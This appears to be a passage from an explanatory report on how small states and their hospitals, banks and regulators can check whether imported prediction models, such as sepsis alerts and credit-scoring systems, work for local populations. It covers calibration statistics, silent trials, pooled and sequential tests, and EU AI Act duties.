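| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC, second version | Score that caught 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Of every 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 41 developed sepsis. The alert caught 25 of them, missed 16 and flagged about 160 people who didn't have it. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer false alarms but missed more cases. Part of the difference in scores may come from local training, since each hospital in effect used a slightly different model.

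These figures also leave out some patients. The second version's scores are unreliable in the first hour if a blood count isn't ready, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. As with the people who score low on a chest X-ray, the published sensitivity doesn't cover them.

A model's measured performance also depends on how the disease is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham health system without showing staff the scores. They checked the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition, and the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A hospital abroad that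 defined sepsis differently from the developer could therefore get a very different AUC even if its patients were just like the original ones.

The first version's AUC differed by 0.19 between the best and worst of four health systems in one country. In the childhood anaemia study, moving a model to a new country lowered the AUC by only 0.03 to 0.06 on average. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is a range and the other an average, but they show that hospitals can differ as much as countries do. If the first version had scored 0.70 in Barbados, that would have been within the range for American hospitals. To attribute a lower score to the country, a researcher would need to use the same definition in several hospitals in both places and find a gap larger than the usual differences between hospitals. A state with one main hospital can't make that comparison alone, but it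 can still test whether the alert works for its own patients.

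## How a deployer can find harm that no malfunction reveals

A hospital can find out whether an imported alert works for its own patients only by comparing the alert's predictions with those patients' later outcomes. Routine monitoring seldom includes this comparison, so an alert can be inaccurate for the local population for years without anyone noticing.

### What ordinary monitoring compares

An IT department usually tracks uptime, the share of time a system responds. A credit model that answers every request has excellent uptime even if it rejects applicants it should approve. The vendor may also supply accuracy figures, but these come from its own tests, which include few or no residents of the small state.

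Drift alarms go off when a system's inputs, scores or accuracy change from an earlier period, so they can miss an error that was there from the start. Suppose a bank's imported model has overestimated the risk of seasonal hotel workers since the bank installed it. Each year similar people apply and get similar scores, and accepted borrowers default at the same rate, so no alarm goes off.

Published tests often have a similar gap. Riley and colleagues cite a review of 78 external validation studies, 68% of which did not report checking calibration.

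### Checks that need no outcomes

The easiest check is to compare local inputs with the training data. The deployer asks the developer for the range and average of each feature, then counts how many local people fall outside the range. If a tenth of a bank's applicants live on remittances and the training data had no such households, the model is extrapolating for a tenth of its cases. The comparison can also reveal that a laboratory reports cholesterol in different units. A developer may refuse to share these figures, which is one reason Shareef wants vendors to supply a machine-readable list of their training-data sources. The check can't detect a feature that is within range but means something different locally, as a change of employer does on a tourist island.

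Running a second tool on the same people adds little cost, especially if it is a free published calculator. Comparing the results can expose very large errors, as in the Eastern Caribbean, where one calculator put 31% of people above the treatment threshold and another put 2%.

A silent trial takes longer. The system scores real cases while staff work as usual without seeing the scores. The deployer learns how many people the system would flag and how often it would disagree with staff. Médecins Sans Frontières saved time in Manila by scoring X-rays that its radiologists had already read. A hospital running a silent trial should name a doctor to review the most alarming hidden scores, since it can't ethically ignore a warning that may be right.

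Silent trials have another advantage. Staff who act on a prediction can change the outcome, and in a silent trial they don't see the predictions. Suppose a calculator gives 100 people a 20% risk of a heart attack, and 20 of them would have one without treatment. If doctors treat them all and treatment cuts the risk by a quarter, 15 have heart attacks. The predicted risk then looks a third too high, although it was correct for untreated patients.

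### Checks against what happened

Once outcomes are known, the deployer can add up everyone's predicted risk and compare the sum with the number of events. If 2,000 people have an average predicted risk of 1%, the expected number of events is 20. If 32 occur, the observed-to-expected ratio is 32 ÷ 20, or 1.6. Errors can cancel out and leave the ratio near 1, so the deployer should also compute it for large groups and for people near the threshold.

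This comparison leaves out people the system refused, whose outcomes a lender never sees. To learn about them, the deployer has to accept or test some of them at random. In the earlier lending example, the imported model estimated a 20% risk of default for each of 200 hotel workers, when their true risk was 5%. The bank could lend to 50 of them, chosen at random, and decide beforehand that five or fewer defaults would count as evidence against the model. That result would occur less than 5% of the time if the model was right, and about 96% of the time if the true risk was 5%.

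The trial is affordable too. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $1,000, as in that example, the bank should expect to lose about $6,000 if the model is right and make about $2,250 if it is wrong. If the model is wrong, the bank would also find 150 more customers it had been turning away. The bank should keep the trial loans small, because defaulting harms the borrower as well.

Each complaint or staff override takes little effort to review, but somebody has to keep reading them for as long as the system is in use. A useful log records who overruled the system, for which kind of case and why. If loan officers overturn 30% of the system's refusals of hotel workers but only 3% of its other refusals, the bank has a reason to investigate before any loan falls due. The officers may be wrong, so the log can't replace data on outcomes. Shareef proposes that every automated decision come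 with an explanation and that appeals go, typically within 72 hours, to a human reviewer with real authority to overturn the decision.

Complaints can also reveal harm to people who don't appear in the deployer's records, such as the Pacific families who lose a way to receive money when a foreign bank withdraws. A deployer will hear from them only if it accepts complaints from people who aren't its customers.

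### How much a few events can show

Chance affects a ratio based on few events much more than one based on many. Statisticians calculate the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale:

standard error of the log ratio = √((1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* × *p*))

Here *n* is the number of people and *p* the share who have the outcome, so *n* × *p* is the number of events. To get a 95% interval, the deployer multiplies the standard error by 1.96 and takes the exponential of the result, which gives a multiplier. Dividing the ratio by this multiplier gives the lower limit, and multiplying the ratio by it gives the upper limit. In the example above, 32 of 2,000 people had the outcome, so the standard error is 0.175 and the multiplier is 1.41. The interval runs from 1.6 ÷ 1.41 to 1.6 × 1.41, or about 1.1 to 2.3.

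| Expected events | Observed events | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| 8 | 13 | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| 8 | 16 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.2 |
| 100 | 105 | 1.05 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

With 13 events instead of the expected eight, the ratio is about the same as with 32 instead of 20, but its interval includes 1, so chance could explain the excess. The interval also includes 2.8, so the result doesn't show that the model is accurate. If a health ministry reported "no significant difference", that finding would reflect the size of its sample more than the quality of its calculator.

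Small states can still detect large errors. If a model predicts eight events and the true risk is double that, the interval for the ratio of observed to predicted events will exclude 1 about seven times in ten. With 20 predicted events, it will do so more than nine times in ten.

Detecting smaller errors takes far more data. For a standard error of 0.1, which gives a margin of roughly 20% in either direction, a deployer needs about 100 events. If 1% of people have the event, that means 9,900 people. A screening programme that sees a tenth of the population each year would reach that number in under four months in Vanuatu (population about 320,000) and in about 17 months in Dominica (about 70,000). In Tuvalu (11,000), it would take nine years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

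A test needs fewer people when the outcome is common. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) plan a test of a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will get worse, which happens to 43% of them. For a margin of error of about 11%, the formula gives around 420 patients. By the same formula, a lender with a 15% default rate would need only about 570 loans for a margin near 20%.

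One hundred events is also the usual minimum for judging more than the total. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large dataset, and they recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues treat such rules as a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the model's predictions vary.

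A simulation in their 2024 paper shows how misleading a smaller test can be. They simulated 100 tests of the COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, assuming the model was perfectly calibrated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 5% or less, the observed risk ranged from zero to about 30% across the tests. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. A hospital that ran one such test and adjusted the model to fit the resulting curve could easily make a good model worse.

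### Getting more from scarce data

States can pool their event counts. Suppose six islands use the same version of a model, the model predicts eight events on each, and together they observe 72. The combined ratio of observed to predicted events is 72 ÷ 48, or 1.5, with an interval of 1.2 to 1.9. This is clearer evidence that the model predicts too few events than any one island could have produced alone. Each island needs to share only its observed and predicted totals, so no patient's record has to leave the country.

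But the pooled ratio may be wrong for some islands. A hierarchical model allows for this by estimating how much the islands differ and pulling each island's own ratio towards the group average. It uses the same precision weighting as the earlier calculation that combined a prior with local loans. The pull is stronger when an island has few events or when the islands are very similar.

Suppose one of the six islands observed exactly the eight events it expected, so its own ratio is 1. If the islands' true ratios typically differed from the average by about 20%, the hierarchical estimate for this island would be about 1.4, which depends mostly on the group rather than the island's own record. If they differed by about twice as much, the estimate would be 1.2. The 12 studies of the blood-clot model that Riley and colleagues analysed in 2016 differed by roughly this larger amount. The spread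 is hard to estimate from only six islands, and a prior from its neighbours can fit an unusual island no better than one from a large economy. States should therefore pool with countries that have similar diseases or industries, even if they are far away.

A *sequential test* saves time instead of adding people. A deployer who computes an ordinary 95% interval every month will eventually get a false alarm, because each look is another chance to be unlucky. A sequential test sets stricter limits that allow for repeated looks. To detect a model that predicts half the true number of events, the deployer keeps a running score:

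score = 0.69 × observed events − expected events

The score measures how much better a ratio of 2 explains the events than a ratio of 1 does. With limits of 2.8 and −1.6, the test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time and misses a true doubling about 20% of the time. If eight events are expected and thirteen occur, the score is 1.0 and the deployer keeps counting. Sixteen events give 3.1, which raises the alarm, and eight give −2.5, which clears the model of a doubling. The test needs about five expected events on average to reach a result, while an equally reliable single check needs about nine. It would usually clear a model whose ratio was 1.3, so it suits urgent safety checks better than fine adjustment. Detecting a model that predicts twice as many events as occur requires a second score.

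If the total is wrong, the deployer should usually adjust the overall level first, because a handful of events is too few to refit the whole model. Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, using a model of five-year survival in people with COPD. They developed it on English patients diagnosed between 2004 and 2012 and applied it to later patients, including separate groups from London and the North East.

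The average AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but the predicted odds were off by a factor of up to 1.6. Resetting the level generally brought this error close to zero. The North East group had only 235 patients, about as many as a small state might collect. But all the regions share a health service and a national economy, so the ranking may have stayed more accurate than it would across borders. In one setting where the average error was almost zero, the interval still included errors in the odds of 22% in one direction and 40% in the other.

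### Explaining a credit model's lost accuracy

Resetting the level won't help a lender whose model ranks borrowers badly. Many lenders track ranking with the KS statistic, the largest gap at any score between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who fall below it. If 70% of defaulters but only 30% of repayers fall below the best cutoff, KS is 40%. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, published in April, sets out four steps for finding out why KS has dropped:

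1. Rule out chance. The lender repeatedly draws random samples from its own earlier and current loans and computes the change in KS each time. It continues only if the whole 95% interval is worse than a limit set in advance, such as a fall of 20%.
2. Allow for a change in business. The lender sets aside products that it sold in only one of the two periods and reweights the earlier loans to match the current mix of the rest. In one simulation, KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8% because a product with easily ranked borrowers shrank from 70% of loans to 30%. After reweighting, the remaining fall was only 1.5%.
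3. Allow for a change in applicants. A second model learns to tell earlier applicants from current ones, and the lender gives more weight to earlier applicants who resemble current ones. When a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of applicants, KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting lowered the earlier figure to 20.7%, so the new mix of applicants explained the fall.
4. Attribute the rest to the model. In another simulation, KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3% and reweighting barely changed the earlier figure. The lender would then consider refitting or replacing the model.

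The method compares a lender's borrowers with its earlier ones, so, like a drift alarm, it misses a model that has ranked islanders badly from the first day, because its performance never fell. The lender could instead use the method to compare its borrowers with the developer's, which would help explain why the model ranks islanders worse than the people it learned from. But the developer would have to share individual loan records, and Wang tested the method only on simulated data from two periods.

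Fully explaining why a model performs poorly doesn't make it good enough. In the third step, the software hadn't changed, but it separated the current applicants poorly, with a KS of 21.5%. An island bank in that position would know why its model works badly and would still be refusing good customers.

The method also needs many defaults. With 50 defaults in each period, a KS of 40% has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. KS would have to fall by more than half before the lender could confirm that the drop exceeded 20%. The third step can also find differences that aren't there. In Wang's last simulation, earlier and current applicants had identical features by design, yet the second model separated them with an AUC of 0.644 instead of about 0.5. A lender should measure that AUC on records the second model was not trained on, especially if the lender has only a few hundred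 records.

### Who has to look

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that require developers to consider local fit. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, hiring software and many medical devices. The current rule on data, in the fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires data sets to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, but only "to the extent required by the intended purpose". The developer states that purpose, so one that sells a credit model across the EU could argue that its setting is the whole Union, which would make Maltese borrowers a tiny share of the relevant data.

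Deployers also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use". Banks can meet this duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk, they must suspend it and tell the developer and the authorities. They must also tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them in areas such as credit or hiring, which makes complaints more likely. But if the instructions don't mention local outcomes, a deployer may comply without ever comparing predictions with what happened.

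The article requires deployers to keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. A bank that kept its logs for only the minimum period would delete its 12-month default predictions before it could check them.

Developers have a separate duty to collect data on how their systems perform after sale. The European Commission's *Article 72* says that these data may come from deployers, and it requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. This could be the most useful of the duties for a small EU state because the developer can combine results from many countries, but it would help only if the developer analysed those results by country.

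EU legislators postponed most of these rules in July 2026. Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Articles 10 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law did not postpone Article 72, which took effect on 2 August 2026 under the Act's general timetable, so for now developers must monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. The technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, is finished.

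The Act will cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The law firm Cooley explains that the exemption applies to a whole model line, so a developer that lawfully sold one copy before that date can keep selling the same design. A Maltese bank could therefore install an exempt credit model in 2029.

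The Act does little for small states outside the EU. Cooley writes that it applies to organisations that place AI on the EU market or whose AI outputs are used in the EU. It does not cover a model sold only to a bank in Samoa. If the company also sells the model in Europe, the Samoan bank may benefit from better documentation, but the European checks will concern European uses. A Samoan regulator that accepts a foreign approval should therefore ask which population the evidence came from.

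Samoa's own banking, health and consumer laws may give some protection, and the purchase contract can add more. A buyer can ask for the right to run a silent trial, keep the scores and publish the results. Shareef proposes 30 days' notice of any model change, and a test showing that the share of true cases the system catches differs by no more than five percentage points between groups. The notice would be valuable because an update can undo a local adjustment without anyone realising. The test is harder for a small state to verify. If the system catches about 90% of cases, measuring the difference between two groups to within five points takes about 280 confirmed cases in each.

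Shareef treats being notified of model changes as a goal for later rather than something most small states can demand now. He recommends that they bargain and audit together through bodies such as the Caribbean Community and the Pacific Islands Forum. These bodies could also collect the totals needed for pooled checks.

### When the alternative is no tool at all

Checking takes time, and people can die during the delay. If screening software would find 20 extra cases of tuberculosis a year, a six-month silent trial delays about ten diagnoses. A minister with no cyclone forecast can't wait for several cyclones to test a new forecasting system. And if a country has too few events to detect a moderate error, a long trial may delay the benefits without showing whether there is one.

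The objection is strong when a tool only adds something, such as an early warning or an extra test. A wrong score may then waste money or cause needless worry, but nobody loses the care they already had. The deployer can start at once, keep existing services running and count outcomes along the way. It can still compare inputs and run a second tool first, since those checks take only days.

The objection is much weaker when a tool can take something away. A credit model that replaces a loan officer may refuse people the officer would have accepted. Without the model, the officer would still be lending, so those applicants lose nothing during a silent trial. A tool that at first only adds something can also come to take something away. Staff may begin by sending extra patients for tests because software flagged them, and later stop testing patients whom it cleared. The deployer should treat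 stopping those tests as a new decision and check the software again before making it.

### Adopt, adjust or refuse

Before seeing any results, the deployer should decide how large an error would change its plans. A clinic might accept a calculator whose observed-to-expected ratio is between 0.75 and 1.33. With 100 events expected and 105 observed, the whole interval for the ratio is within those limits, so the clinic can rely on the predicted total. With 8 expected and 13 observed, most of the interval is outside them, and the clinic needs more data.

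| What the deployer has found | The tool only adds help or warnings | The tool can refuse or withdraw something |
|---|---|---|
| Too few outcomes to judge | Adopt, keep existing services and count outcomes | Run it silently or pool results with similar states |
| The total is within the chosen limits and ranking is good | Adopt | Adopt, but keep accepting or testing a random few of those it refuses |
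| The total is wrong but ranking is good | Adjust the level | Adjust the level before it affects anyone |
| It ranks people no better than current practice | Refuse if the money would do more good elsewhere | Refuse |
| The developer won't allow local checks | Adopt only if there is nothing better | Refuse |

The limits should depend on how much harm an error does. A bank loses far more from a default than from refusing a good customer, so it has reason to lend cautiously. But the refused applicant may lose much more from the refusal than the bank does, perhaps a boat or a term at college. A regulator who sets limits for the whole market should count that loss too.
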